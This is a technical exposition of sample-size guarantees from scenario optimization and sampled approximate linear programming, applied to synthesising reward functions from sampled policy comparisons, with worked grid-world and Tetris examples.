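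This inequality holds for any separable data, random or not. Independent sampling is needed only at the end, to turn a statement about omitted points into one about future points. Raginsky and Recht credit the result to a 1974 book by Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Similarly, in the proof of the average bound, the limit of D failures holds for any N + 1 comparisons, and only the step that gives each vₖ the same expected value needs random draws.

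The classifier bound uses (R/m)² where the scenario bound uses the number of variables. If a designer bounded the length of w, as Abbeel and Ng do, and could reach a margin of R/5 over the whole task, the classifier bound's numerator would be 25 for any number of features. The scenario bound's numerator would be 65 for the block experiment, which has 65 variables. However, the classifier bound limits only the chance of a reversed comparison, not the chance of a missed margin.

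A related result applies when the designer draws constraints from a finite list without replacement. *Clarksons Algorithm for Violator Spaces* (2009) presents it as the Sampling Lemma and credits it to Gärtner and Welzl. In the terms used here, the expected fraction of undrawn constraints that the solution violates equals the expected number of support constraints in a sample of N + 1, divided by N + 1. The 128-by-128 grid with one acceptable policy had a fringe of 49,152 constraints. If the designer drew 6,499 of them, the solution would violate on average at most 1% of the remaining 42,653, or about 427. A list this short doesn't need sampling, but the calculation would be the same for one a million times longer.

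### From the average to a high-probability bound

Even when the average of V is small, some samples can give a large V. Calafiore and Campi first addressed this with Markov's inequality, which states that a non-negative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its mean divided by ε. V therefore exceeds ε with probability at most D / (ε(N + 1)). This bound is valid but requires far more samples than necessary, since dividing β by ten multiplies the required sample size by ten.

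Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, published the sharp version in 2008:

Pr{ V > ε } ≤ Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to D − 1

Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than D heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. A simple example with one variable is finding the smallest number that is at least as large as every draw, which is the largest draw. When no single value has positive probability, V exceeds ε only if none of the N draws landed in the top ε of the distribution, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ.

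The table shows how many samples each bound requires when D = 10, ε = 1% and β = 1 in 100,000.

| Bound on the chance that V exceeds ε | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 2005: D / (ε(N + 1)) | 99,999,999 |
| 2006: C(N, D)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᴰ | 8,675 |
| 2008: the binomial sum | 2,942 |

The 2008 bound is exact for what Campi and Garatti call fully supported problems, in which any sample of D or more constraints has exactly D support constraints with probability one. Their proof extends the leave-one-out argument. Among m draws, every set of D is equally likely to be the support set, so each has probability 1/C(m, D). A particular set of D draws is the support set when the other m − D draws all satisfy the solution that those D determine. If that solution has violation probability v, this happens with probability (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᴰ. The average of (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᴰ must therefore be 1/C(m, D) for every m, and only one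 distribution of v satisfies this. The binomial sum follows from that distribution by integration. The resulting distribution of V has mean D/(N + 1), so the average bound is also exact for these problems.

For all other convex problems, the sum is only an upper bound and can be very loose. Picallo and Dörfler (2019), in *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization*, give an example in which each constraint confines the solution to a ball of random radius around the origin. The smallest ball determines the feasible set, so there is one support constraint in any dimension. With 30 variables, ε = 5% and 923 samples, the theorem gives a β of 1 in 1,000, while the true chance is 0.95⁹²³, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹. Reward programs for realisable tasks are never fully supported either, because they have at most d support constraints rather than d + 1. Other results tighten the bound by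 using the number of support constraints observed after solving.

The theorem's form has hardly changed since. Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn (2026), in *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control*, state the same binomial sum and use it to keep a simulated Boeing 747 within its output limits. They add a simpler rule that is enough to guarantee it:

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + D)

In the example with ten variables, this rule requires 4,303 samples, 46% more than the 2,942 that the sum itself requires. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to certify that a system with unknown dynamics will stay in a safe region at the next step. Bousquet and colleagues proved a similar result for the support vector machine, which needs a number of examples proportional to n/ε + (1/ε) ln(1/β) in n dimensions.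 Their proof answered a question that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had left open in 1974.

### Do reward programs meet the assumptions?

Like the sampling procedure itself, the following check is a derivation.

The linear program meets the theorem's convexity requirement because its constraints are linear. For a given Δ, the constraint w · Δ ≥ η is linear in w and η, however complicated the environment that produced Δ, and the bounds on the weights are linear too. If each reward had to be 0 or 1, the feasible set would no longer be convex and the theorem wouldn't apply.

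Campi and Garatti also assume that every sampled program is feasible and that its feasible region has an interior, meaning that it contains a small ball. The point w = 0, η = −1 satisfies every comparison strictly, so the region always contains a small ball around it. This argument requires η to be allowed to go negative. Adding the constraint η ≥ 0 doesn't improve the best margin, which is never negative, and can leave the region without an interior. For example, with two contradictory comparisons, the feasible weights would all lie on a flat surface.

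Ties between policies also flatten the region, but the designer can use them to eliminate variables before sampling. With r independent ties, the theorem then holds with D − r in place of D. If the designer can impose every tie, the strict reading of a task therefore needs fewer samples than the looser one for the same ε and β.

The bounds on the weights guarantee that a solution exists, but it may not be unique. Campi and Garatti show that the theorem still holds if the solver picks the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, which is the rule used above. Calafiore and Campi allow other rules, such as picking the solution with the smallest first weight, breaking ties by the smallest second weight, and so on.

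Independence is the assumption a designer is most likely to break. It fails when trajectory pairs share a run, when comparisons are found by search, or when the designer discards sampled comparisons that limit the margin. *Random Sampling with Removal* (2015) points out that once a fixed rule decides which constraints to discard, the remainder is no longer a uniformly random subset and the Sampling Lemma fails. Variants of the scenario theorem allow discarding but require a larger sample.

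Adding comparisons is safer. The theorem allows any fixed convex constraints alongside the random ones, so a designer who worries about the bump into the wall can impose that comparison directly. Doing so uses none of the sample and doesn't increase D. But the designer must choose the comparison before seeing the sample, because one chosen after looking at the first solution makes the final reward depend on the sample in a way the theorem doesn't cover.

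Wu and colleagues criticise an earlier safety guarantee for reusing one β across several stages of inference without dividing it among them. A designer can easily make the same mistake when trying ten sets of features and keeping the reward with the largest margin, because each set is another chance to draw a bad sample. If the ten sets are fixed in advance, using β/10 for each restores the guarantee. Under the 2026 rule, this requires only (2/ε) ln 10 extra samples, or about 461 at ε = 1%.

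The last difficulty is degeneracy, which arises whenever P is discrete. If the designer draws the same comparison twice, removing one copy doesn't change the solution, so neither copy is a support constraint. The sample can then have fewer support constraints than are needed to determine the solution. Many later papers, including that of Geng and colleagues, assume that this has probability zero, which is false for a finite list of policies.

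Campi and Garatti's theorem doesn't assume that coincidences among the constraints have probability zero. Their proof shifts each constraint by a small random amount, which they call heating, to give coincidences probability zero. They apply the theorem to the shifted problem and then let the shifts go to zero. Because the feasible region has an interior, the shifted solutions approach the original one. The bound therefore still holds for a discrete P, but it isn't exact.

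The XOR task, which has two contradictory pairs of comparisons, can be used to check this bound. With a reward for each state-action pair, d = 4 and D = 5. Suppose the designer makes ten uniform draws and sets ε = 49%. The solution's violation probability exceeds ε only if the sample contains neither pair in full, because a full pair makes the solver return the zero reward, which violates no constraints. The true chance of exceeding ε is 0.4%. The theorem's upper bound is 40%, which is valid but about a hundred times higher.

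### A worked example

In the six-cell grid, D = 3. If the designer draws 1,650 comparisons and sets ε = 1%, the binomial sum has three terms, which come to (1 + 16.7 + 138.8) × 0.99¹⁶⁵⁰, or about 1 in 100,000. Campi and Garatti use the same numbers to find the narrowest strip that contains 1,650 random points. The bound is the same for both problems because it depends only on the number of variables, the sample size and ε. The 2006 formula gives 48.4 here, which is useless as a bound on a probability. If the designer knows that the task is realisable, the first two terms are enough, and the bound falls to about 1 in 900,000.

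If many designers each drew 1,650 comparisons from P and solved the program, at most about one in 100,000 would get a reward that fails more than 1% of further comparisons from P. They wouldn't need to know P, only to draw from it. The average bound applies to a single further comparison. Before any draws, the chance that the eventual reward will fail that comparison is at most 3/1,651, or 0.18%.

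The 99.999% describes the procedure that produced this designer's reward, not the chance that the reward is good. Once the reward is fixed, its violation probability either exceeds 1% or doesn't. The bound also covers only the reward that the solver returned under the tie-breaking rule, not every reward that satisfies the sample. The violation probability applies to one new comparison at a time, so a reward with V = 1% would fail about ten of the next 1,000 comparisons and would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing them all.

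The guarantee also doesn't imply that the sample contained the comparison that matters. Suppose that under P the bump has a probability of 0.05%, with the rest again split equally between the two shaded routes. A sample of 1,650 then omits the bump about 44% of the time. In those cases the solver returns the reward that sends the agent into the wall forever. That reward has a violation probability of 0.05%, a twentieth of the level the designer would accept.

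## What do the results on approximate linear programming add?

The scenario theorem covers only the reward that the solver returns. If a designer watches the agent walk into the wall, adds the missing comparison and solves again, the theorem gives no guarantee for the new reward. *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (de Farias and Van Roy, 2004) bounds the violation probability of every solution that satisfies the sample, so a bound of this kind also covers the new reward. The paper then examines when a solution with few violations is also a good one.

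### The approximate linear program

Reward synthesis starts from behaviour and looks for a reward. Approximate linear programming goes the other way. The designer already knows what each action costs and wants the value function, from which good behaviour follows. Let g(s, a) be the cost of action a in state s, and let J*(s) be the lowest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve from s. Now take any function J that satisfies

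J(s) ≤ g(s, a) + γ E[J(s′)] for every state s and action a,

where s′ is the random next state. Such a J can't exceed J* anywhere. Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2009), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming via a Smoothed Linear Program*, show this by applying the inequality to its own right-hand side again and again. Each round replaces one more step of J with actual costs, and discounting shrinks whatever is left of J. The highest function that satisfies the constraints is therefore J* itself, and a linear program finds it by maximising a weighted sum of the values J(s).

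In a problem with one state, two actions with costs 1 and 3, and γ = 0.9, the constraints are J ≤ 1 + 0.9J and J ≤ 3 + 0.9J, which simplify to J ≤ 10 and J ≤ 30. The largest J that satisfies both is 10, which is the discounted cost of always taking the first action.

Larger problems have too many unknowns, so the designer writes J(s) as a weighted sum of D features of the state. That leaves D variables but still one constraint for each state-action pair, and a network of ten queues holding up to 20 jobs each has about 1.7 × 10¹³ states. De Farias and Van Roy therefore draw N pairs at random and impose only their constraints. They also confine the weights to a bounding set chosen beforehand, because a sampled program may otherwise have no maximum. In the one-state example, a sample with neither action would let J grow without bound.

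### A guarantee for every solution that fits the sample

Their first theorem applies to any linear constraints that some point satisfies. In the notation used here, it requires

N ≥ (4/ε)(D ln(12/ε) + ln(2/β))

independent draws from P. With probability at least 1 − β, every point that satisfies all N sampled constraints then has a violation probability of at most ε. The reward program meets the theorem's one assumption, because the zero reward with η = 0 satisfies every comparison. In the six-cell grid, with D = 3, ε = 1% and β = 1 in 100,000, the formula gives 13,391 samples, where the scenario theorem needed 1,650.

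The proof uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a family of sets is. In reward synthesis, each comparison is a point Δ in d-dimensional space, and each choice of weights and margin defines a flat boundary with the violated comparisons on one side. The VC-dimension is the size of the largest set of points that such boundaries can split in every possible way. In the plane, lines can split the corners of a triangle in all eight ways. No line can separate one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other pair, which is the XOR problem again, and every other set of four points also has a split that no line can make. The VC-dimension is therefore three in the plane and d + 1 in d dimensions, which equals D.

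De Farias and Van Roy take the rest of the proof from a textbook on learning theory. For the grid, the standard argument adds an imaginary second batch of 13,391 comparisons. If some reward satisfies the whole first batch but has a violation probability above 1%, it will probably violate at least 67 comparisons in the second. Suppose the two batches are then shuffled together and dealt out again. For any particular set of 67 or more violated comparisons, the chance that they all land in the second batch is at most 2⁻⁶⁷, or about 7 × 10⁻²¹.

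There are infinitely many rewards, but we can count those that violate the same comparisons in the pool as one. With a VC-dimension of three, the rewards can produce at most (2eN/3)³ different sets of violations, about 1.4 × 10¹³. Multiplying the two numbers, and doubling the result to allow for bad rewards that happen to violate few comparisons in the second batch, gives about 2 × 10⁻⁷, well below 1 in 100,000. The calculation doesn't depend on the total number of constraints.

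De Farias and Van Roy also give a geometric intuition. Rescaling a constraint doesn't change which points violate it, so every constraint can be treated as a vector of length one, which places them all on a sphere of low dimension. After enough draws, every constraint on the sphere has a sampled one close by. This explains why the required sample size doesn't depend on the number of constraints, but it suggests a larger sample than is needed, because the number of points needed to cover a sphere grows exponentially with its dimension, while the theorem's sample size grows only linearly in D.

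### What the designer can do after sampling

The guarantee holds for all feasible rewards at once, so it applies however the designer picks one. These consequences for reward synthesis are derived directly from the theorem.

The designer can stop the solver early, as long as the current weights satisfy the sampled comparisons with the reported margin. She can also add a second objective, for example by accepting any reward with at least half the best margin and choosing among those the one with the most zero weights or the one from which a learner improves fastest. She can try twenty such rewards on a simulated agent and keep her favourite. She doesn't have to divide β among these attempts, because a single β covers every reward she could have chosen.

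The uniform bound also doesn't require convexity. It still applies when each weight must be 0 or 1, where the scenario theorem doesn't, because a 0-or-1 reward that satisfies the sampled constraints is still one of the feasible rewards. Such a reward may be hard to find, but it has the same guarantee as any other feasible reward.

The designer who saw the agent hit the wall can now repair the reward by adding the bump comparison after the first solution. This only shrinks the set of feasible rewards, and the theorem already covered every reward in the original set. She can search for and add as many failures as she likes, but these comparisons don't count towards N. She must also keep all the original random draws. If she drops one because it holds down the margin, the resulting reward may fall outside the guarantee.

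De Farias and Van Roy compared their result with Calafiore and Campi's early bound, which grows as D/(εβ). They argued that, loosely speaking, a factor of 1/β can be exchanged for ln(1/ε), which multiplies D/ε in their own bound. For linear programs, a guarantee for all feasible solutions would then require only a constant factor more sampled constraints than a guarantee for one. They added that this doesn't extend to general convex programs.

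### When few violations are not enough

A small violation probability means that constraints rarely fail, but the solution may still be far from the original optimum. De Farias and Van Roy illustrate this with a drawing of a two-variable program that has a very large number of redundant constraints. If only a random sample of the constraints remains, the optimum is likely to move far. They note that relaxing one constraint can change the solution of a linear program by an arbitrary amount.

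A solution can violate very few constraints and still be far from the optimum. Suppose we maximise x subject to a million constraints, one of which is x ≤ 1 and the rest are x ≤ 1,000. A uniform sample of 10,000 constraints misses the tight one 99% of the time. The solution is then 1,000 instead of 1, although it violates only one constraint in a million. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number increases the error without changing the violation probability. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the six-cell grid, where leaving out the bump moved the reward for white cells from about −0.313 to 1.

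For the approximate linear program, a second theorem rules out such jumps under extra conditions. It measures error as the average of |J*(s) − J(s)| over states, with the same weights c(s) as in the objective. Suppose that these weights add up to one, that no state has more than A actions, and that the designer will tolerate an extra error equal to a fraction τ of the average optimal cost. The theorem uses the sample-size formula above with a much smaller violation level:

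ε = (1 − γ)τ / (4Aθ)

In the simplest version, θ = (1 + γ)M / (2 × average optimal cost), where M is the largest error that any function in the bounding set makes in any state. If the bounding set contains a solution of the full program, then with probability at least 1 − β

error of the sampled solution ≤ error of the full solution + τ × average optimal cost.

With 20 features, four actions, γ = 0.9, τ = 10%, β = 1 in 100,000 and an M five times the average optimal cost, for example, the violation level is 0.013%. The designer then needs about 7.3 million samples, whether there are a thousand states or 10⁶⁰. De Farias and Van Roy describe their bounds as loose. They aimed to show how the sample size scales, not to find the smallest one that works.

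The theorem also requires a specific distribution P. The designer must draw each state with probability proportional to the discounted number of visits an optimal policy makes to it, starting from a state drawn with the weights c(s), and then pick an action uniformly at random. The full version of the theorem adjusts both θ and P with a function that allows larger errors in states with larger costs.

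### How the proof uses the optimal policy

The slack of a constraint is its right-hand side minus its left-hand side, so a violated constraint has negative slack. If we follow an optimal policy from some state and add up the discounted slack of the constraints for the actions it takes, the total is exactly J* − J at the starting state. In the one-state example, suppose the sample contains only the expensive action, so the solver returns J = 30. The omitted constraint then has slack 1 + 0.9 × 30 − 30 = −2. The discounted sum of this slack over all steps is −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, which equals J* − J = 10 − 30.

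This identity lets de Farias and Van Roy split the error into two parts. The first is the weighted average of J* − J, a difference that is negative where J exceeds J*. The second is twice the total violation along the optimal policy's path, which corrects for those negative terms.

The full solution also satisfies the sampled constraints, so the sampled solution's objective is at least as high. A higher objective means a lower average of J* − J, so the sampled solution's average is at most the full solution's. The full solution never exceeds J*, so its average equals its error.

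The sampling distribution P limits how often violations occur on the optimal policy's path, and the bounding set limits how large they can be. Because P follows the optimal policy's visits, few violations under P mean few on its path. The bound on their frequency grows by a factor of A because P chooses actions uniformly, while only one action in each state matters to the path. No violation can exceed (1 + γ)M, because J is within M of J* at both the current state and the next. The extra τ is the product of the violations' frequency, their maximum size, and the factor 2/(1 − γ), which comes from doubling and summing over time.

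The designer therefore needs to know how often an optimal policy visits each state to compute such a policy. De Farias and Van Roy call this a "major weakness" of their bound, because an optimal policy "is what we are after in the first place". They suggest using the ideal distribution as a guide to which states to sample most. If violations never carry more than C times as much weight under the ideal distribution as under the one actually used, the theorem still holds with C multiplying θ. They leave open how to find a distribution with a small C.

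A careless choice of bounding set also makes M enormous. For a class of queueing networks, de Farias and Van Roy construct a set for which θ grows at most linearly with the number of queues. The sample size then grows roughly with the square of that number, while the number of states grows exponentially. Even for these networks, P depends on the optimal policy.

Lakshminarayanan, Bhatnagar and Szepesvári (2018), in *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes*, called the ideal distribution "unrealistic" and pointed out that nothing limits the mismatch C in general. They also objected that a bounding set can keep the solution finite without making it good. They knew of no work that had removed these weaknesses, and proposed replacing the constraints with a few weighted combinations of them instead of a random subset. Their error bound has no term for distribution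 mismatch, but the designer has to choose the combinations well.

A good value function is also only a step towards a good policy. In *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and Malek (2018) observe that the known bound on the resulting policy's performance requires J to satisfy every constraint, which a sampled solution may not do. They instead take the visit frequencies as the unknowns and bound the policy's cost directly, without knowing the optimal policy. Their sampling method needs two functions that set how much violation to tolerate in each constraint, and the bound depends on the sizes of these functions.

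### Does the error bound carry over to rewards?

The uniform theorem applies to reward synthesis unchanged. The error bound depends on more than linearity, so each step of its proof needs checking against the reward program, as in the derivation below.

The limit on the size of a violation carries over most easily. In the block experiment, exactly one feature equals 1 in each state, so with γ = 0.9 and weights between −1 and 1, every return lies between −10 and 10. No margin can exceed 20, and no policy's return can be more than 20 below another's, so a comparison can miss its margin by at most 40. The bounds on the weights serve the same purpose as the bounding set, and the designer needs no special knowledge to choose them.

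This is enough to prove a weak counterpart of the theorem. If the violation probability is at most 1%, the average shortfall under P is at most 0.4. The sampled program's margin is at least as large as the full program's, so the better policy's lead, averaged over comparisons drawn from P, is at least the full program's margin minus 0.4.

But the designer wants to know what an agent will do when it maximises the reward. That depends on whether an acceptable policy beats the policy the agent chooses. In the approximate linear program, violations along one path add up to the error, so the average over that path is the right quantity to control. Comparisons of whole policies don't add up in this way, and one can fail by a wide margin while all the others hold, barely changing the average under P.

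The objective doesn't help either. In the approximate linear program, it measures the distance to a fixed target, J*, which no fully feasible solution exceeds. Reward synthesis has no such target, because many rewards can realise the same task. Its objective is the smallest lead among the sampled comparisons, which may be high only because the sample missed the hard ones.

Some of the missing structure is present when each constraint concerns a single state-action pair. Let π be an acceptable policy, and let π′ be the policy that the agent learns. Under the computed reward, the advantage of π′ over π is a sum over the discounted visits of π′. Each visit contributes the gain from taking that action once and then following π, instead of following π from the start. This gain is positive only where the reward violates a constraint, so π′ can beat π only by visiting those pairs. If those visits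 are rare, π is close to optimal under the reward.

The ideal P would therefore match the distribution of π′'s visits to state-action pairs. But π′ depends on the reward, which depends on the sample, so the designer can't draw from this distribution in advance. De Farias and Van Roy's ideal distribution is also unknown, but it is fixed before sampling starts. A uniform P may not be close enough to the ideal. For example, an agent that bumps into a wall forever makes nearly all its visits to one state-action pair. On the 128-by-128 grid, a uniform P over the pairs where the action differs from π's gives that pair a probability of 1 in 49,152.

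### Tetris and the smoothed program

The best-known experiments with sampled approximate linear programs date from 2006 to 2012 and use the video game Tetris. Pieces of seven shapes fall onto a board of 20 rows and 10 columns, and the player scores a point for each completed row. The state is the board and the falling piece, so there are up to about 10⁶¹ states. The action is where to place the piece. Researchers had settled on 22 features: the height of each column, the differences between neighbouring columns, the maximum height, the number of holes and a constant.

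Because the ideal distribution was unknown, Farias and Van Roy (2006) used a procedure called bootstrapping. They collected states from games played by a heuristic policy, solved the sampled program, collected new states from games played by the resulting policy, and repeated. Their best policy cleared an average of 4,274 rows per game. Desai, Farias and Moallemi (2012) report this score in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, where they compare methods that use the same 22 features.

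| Method | Best average score, in rows | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled program, states from one weak policy | 698.4 | hours |
| Temporal-difference learning, 1996 (the better of two results) | 4,471 | minutes |
| Sampled program with bootstrapping, 2006 | 4,274 | hours |
| Policy gradient, 2002 | 5,500 | days |
| Smoothed program, states from one weak policy | 11,574 | hours |

Desai and colleagues introduced the smoothed program. They suspected that rarely visited or pathological states were determining the solution, since a hard constraint in such a state counts as much as any other. Their program allows some violation of each constraint but limits the average violation to a budget. With a budget of zero, it is the same as the original program.

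For each sample size, they drew ten sets of states from the weak policy, solved the program with a range of budgets, and tested every resulting policy on the same 3,000 sequences of pieces. Scores rose about tenfold as the budget grew from zero to 0.0205, but were lower at 0.041. The effect was larger when future rewards counted for more. In a comparison at a discount factor of 0.999, policies from the hard-constraint program cleared an average of 1.9 rows, while those with a budget of about 0.02 cleared 2,227.

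Desai and colleagues also prove a sampling bound for the smoothed program, but it assumes the same ideal distribution and a known bounding set. The version they ran had neither, and they say their main guarantees don't apply to it. These methods also hadn't reached the best score possible with their features. Desai and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Szita and Lőrincz, whose heuristic search over the weights reached an average of 350,000 rows. That search took a month of computing time and relied on adjustments specific to Tetris.

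A reward-synthesis program could have a similar budget, much as Ng and Russell's penalty allows some constraints to fail, but the case for one is weaker. In Tetris, the constraints keep J below J*, which nobody needs for its own sake, and giving that up allowed a better approximation. In reward synthesis, the comparisons define the task, and a budget that lets rare ones fail could let the comparison involving the bump into the wall fail even when the sample contains it.

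## How does the number of samples grow with the number of features?

The Tetris programs had 22 features. A designer who wants a reward to express finer distinctions will add more, and each adds another weight to determine from the sampled comparisons. The scenario theorem's binomial sum can be used to calculate how many more samples an extra feature requires, but this takes a numerical search for N. Alamo, Tempo and colleagues (2013), in *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems*, derive a formula that avoids the search.

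Their derivation takes a few lines. The sum has terms C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to D − 1. Pick any number a above 1 and multiply each term by a to the power D − 1 − i, which can only increase it. Then extend the sum to i = N, which also can only increase it. By the binomial theorem, the total is now a to the power D − 1, times (1 − ε + ε/a)ᴺ. Setting a = e and requiring the result to be at most β gives

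N ≥ (e/(e − 1)) · (1/ε) · (ln(1/β) + D − 1)

The constant e/(e − 1) is about 1.58, compared with 2 in the simpler rule quoted earlier. In a reward program, D − 1 is d, the number of features. The sample size therefore grows linearly in d and in 1/ε but only logarithmically in 1/β, and it doesn't depend on the total number of constraints. At ε = 1%, each extra feature requires 158 more comparisons. Making β ten times smaller requires 364 more, however many features there are, so there is little reason to accept a large β.

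The table uses ε = 1% and β = one in a million. The exact figures come from *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari, 2017), which computed them from the binomial sum for programs with 11, 101 and 1,001 variables. The last column applies the uniform formula of de Farias and Van Roy with d + 1 variables.

| Features, d | Scenario theorem, exact | Scenario theorem, closed form | Uniform formula |
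|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,431 | 3,768 | 37,000 |
| 100 | 15,588 | 18,006 | 292,243 |
| 1,000 | 115,786 | 160,384 | 2,844,671 |

The closed form is 10% too high at 10 features and 39% too high at 1,000. Alamo and colleagues give a second formula that does better in high dimension:

N ≥ (1/ε) · (ln(1/β) + D − 1 + √(2(D − 1) ln(1/β)))

With 1,000 features, this formula gives 118,005 comparisons, which is within 2% of the exact number. With 10 features, it gives 4,044, which is more than the simpler formula gives.

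### Why the uniform formula asks for more

Each feature adds 2,836 comparisons to the sample size in the uniform formula at ε = 1%, about 18 times as many as in the scenario formula. Some of the difference comes from loose constants in the proof. The rest arises because the uniform guarantee covers every reward that fits the sample, not only the one the solver returns.

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the vectors Δ are spread evenly around a circle and the designer draws 1,000 of them. Any line that satisfies all the sampled constraints can cut off only part of the circle between two neighbouring draws. (The margin η is negative here, which the uniform theorem allows.) A program that pushes the line in one fixed direction cuts into the gap at that end of the circle, which averages 0.2% of the circumference. Another feasible line cuts into the largest of the 1,000 gaps,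 which averages about 0.75%. As N grows, the gap at a fixed point shrinks like 1/N, while the largest gap shrinks like (ln N)/N. The factor ln(12/ε) in the uniform formula reflects the same effect.

### When linear growth is unavoidable

For fully supported programs, the binomial sum is exact, so no better analysis can reduce the required N, which is at least roughly D/ε. Reward programs with a positive margin have at least one fewer support constraint than fully supported programs, but the following example, derived for this purpose, shows that the growth can still be linear.

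Suppose the first feature favours the better policy in every comparison, by a random amount between 1 and 2, while the other d − 1 features differ by random amounts between −1 and 1, independent of which policy is better. The best reward for the whole task puts a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the others. With a finite sample, the solver can always raise the smallest sampled lead a little by putting small weights on the useless features. It stops when d comparisons tie for the smallest lead, because it has d unknowns to adjust (d − 1 weights and the margin). Once N is large compared with d, there are almost always d support constraints, and the violation probability averages about d/(N + 1), or about 1% with 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons.

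This is overfitting, and the extra comparisons guard against it. Every shortcut below either limits how closely the solver can tune the reward to the sample or measures afterwards how closely it did.

### Fewer directions to determine

The simplest way to reduce the number of samples is to impose equalities. If a task with 100 features has 40 independent ties and the designer imposes them all as equalities, only 60 weights remain free, and the closed-form sample count falls from 18,006 to 11,678.

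Schildbach and colleagues obtain a similar reduction from inequalities. They define the support rank of a family of constraints as the number of variables minus the dimension of the largest subspace that the family can never restrict. A family can't have more support constraints than its support rank, so the rank can replace D in the formula. The proof resembles the Helly argument for D, but is carried out in the subspace that the constraints do restrict.

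In the block experiment, which has 64 features, each policy's feature expectations add up to 10, so the entries of every Δ add up to zero. Adding the same number to all 64 weights therefore doesn't change any comparison, so the support rank is 64 instead of 65. This saves 158 comparisons out of about 12,300.

The savings are larger when comparisons of one kind involve only a few features. Suppose a driving reward has 100 features, and the designer builds a family of trajectory pairs that differ only in the same five. The five feature weights and the margin give a support rank of 6, so 2,977 comparisons from that family are enough at the same ε and β. The designer has to know this structure before sampling. Comparisons between whole policies rarely have it, because a change in behaviour at one state usually shifts every feature expectation a little.

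When there are several families, Schildbach and colleagues sample each one separately and give each its own ε and β. In their numerical example, a program with 1,001 variables finds the smallest box in 500 dimensions that contains a random point. Each coordinate's constraint involves only two of the variables, so 2,311 samples per coordinate replace 115,786. The larger sample limits the chance that the point leaves the box in any coordinate, whereas the smaller one only limits the chance for each coordinate separately. If each of the 500 coordinates independently failed 1% of the time, the box would contain the point less than 1% of the time. A designer can add up the violation levels of the families to get an overall bound, which loses little with two or three families of comparisons but a lot with 500.

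### Limiting the sum of the weights

So far each weight has had its own bounds, from −1 to 1. The designer could instead limit the sum of the weights' absolute values, for example to 1, which is called l1-regularisation. The program stays linear, and its solutions tend to have many weights that are exactly zero. If k weights are nonzero, the solution typically depends on k comparisons, because there are k + 1 unknowns and the limit on the sum determines one of them.

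Campi and Carè (2013), in *Random Convex Programs with L1-Regularization*, study sampled programs that minimise the largest of N random losses. Maximising a margin has this form, with the loss −w · Δ. They show that l1-regularisation gives the same kind of guarantee with significantly fewer samples, and derive explicit bounds.

A separate calculation gives an idea of the possible saving. Suppose the solver picks five features out of 1,000. It isn't correct to set d = 5 in the closed form, because the solver chose the five after seeing the sample. But there are only about 8 × 10¹² ways to choose five features, and dividing β by that number covers all of them at once. Since N depends on the logarithm of β, the cost is modest:

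N ≥ 158.2 × (13.8 + 29.7 + 5) ≈ 7,700

The formula for 1,000 features requires about 160,000 samples. The designer must set the limit of five in advance, and the guarantee does not hold if the solver returns a reward that exceeds that limit.

For approximate linear programs, Petrik, Taylor and colleagues (2010), in *Feature Selection Using Regularization in Approximate Linear Programs for Markov Decision Processes*, bound the size of violations instead of their probability. They limit the sum of the absolute weights to ψ, leaving out the weight of the constant feature. They also assume that rewards, transition probabilities and features change smoothly, at rates of at most K_r, K_P and K_φ per unit of distance between states. If every state has a sampled state within distance c, no constraint is violated by more than

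c · K_r + c · ψ · (K_φ + γ K_P)

The number of features doesn't appear in the bound. A smaller ψ tightens the bound but leaves fewer value functions to choose from, and Petrik and colleagues use this trade-off to set ψ. In their experiments, programs with large feature sets were competitive with least-squares policy iteration, a standard method, which was run with small feature sets chosen by hand.

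For rewards, suppose every possible comparison has a sampled one whose Δ is within c of its own in each entry. The two leads then differ by at most c · ψ, so no comparison misses the margin by more than that. If each weight were bounded separately, the limit would be c · d. This coverage is hard to achieve because the number of samples required grows exponentially with the dimension of the space.

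### Counting support constraints after solving

A program with 1,000 features may have a solution that depends on only ten comparisons, and the designer can check this once the solver has finished. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, turn the count into a guarantee. The designer removes the active constraints (those that hold with equality) one at a time, solves again, and counts how often the solution changes. If the count is k, the violation probability is at most ε(k), except with probability β. To find ε(k), solve

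(β/(N + 1)) · Σ C(m, k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N, k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from m = k to N

for t between 0 and 1. Then ε(k) = 1 − t.

One test of the bound used the smallest ball containing 1,000 random points in 100 dimensions. With 101 variables and β = 10⁻⁶, the original theorem bounds the violation probability at 15.17%. Accounting for the solution's 28 support constraints lowers the bound to 6.71%. The true violation probability was 3.67%. Over 500 repetitions, the number of support constraints ranged from 20 to 43, and the bound held every time.

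The bound would have been 5.97% if the number of support constraints, 28, had been known in advance, but it was only observed afterwards. Campi and Garatti show that substituting the observed count into the old formula is an error, because the bound has to hold over all the counts that might have occurred. The correction is small, but it makes the new bound slightly worse than the old one when the count is close to the number of variables.

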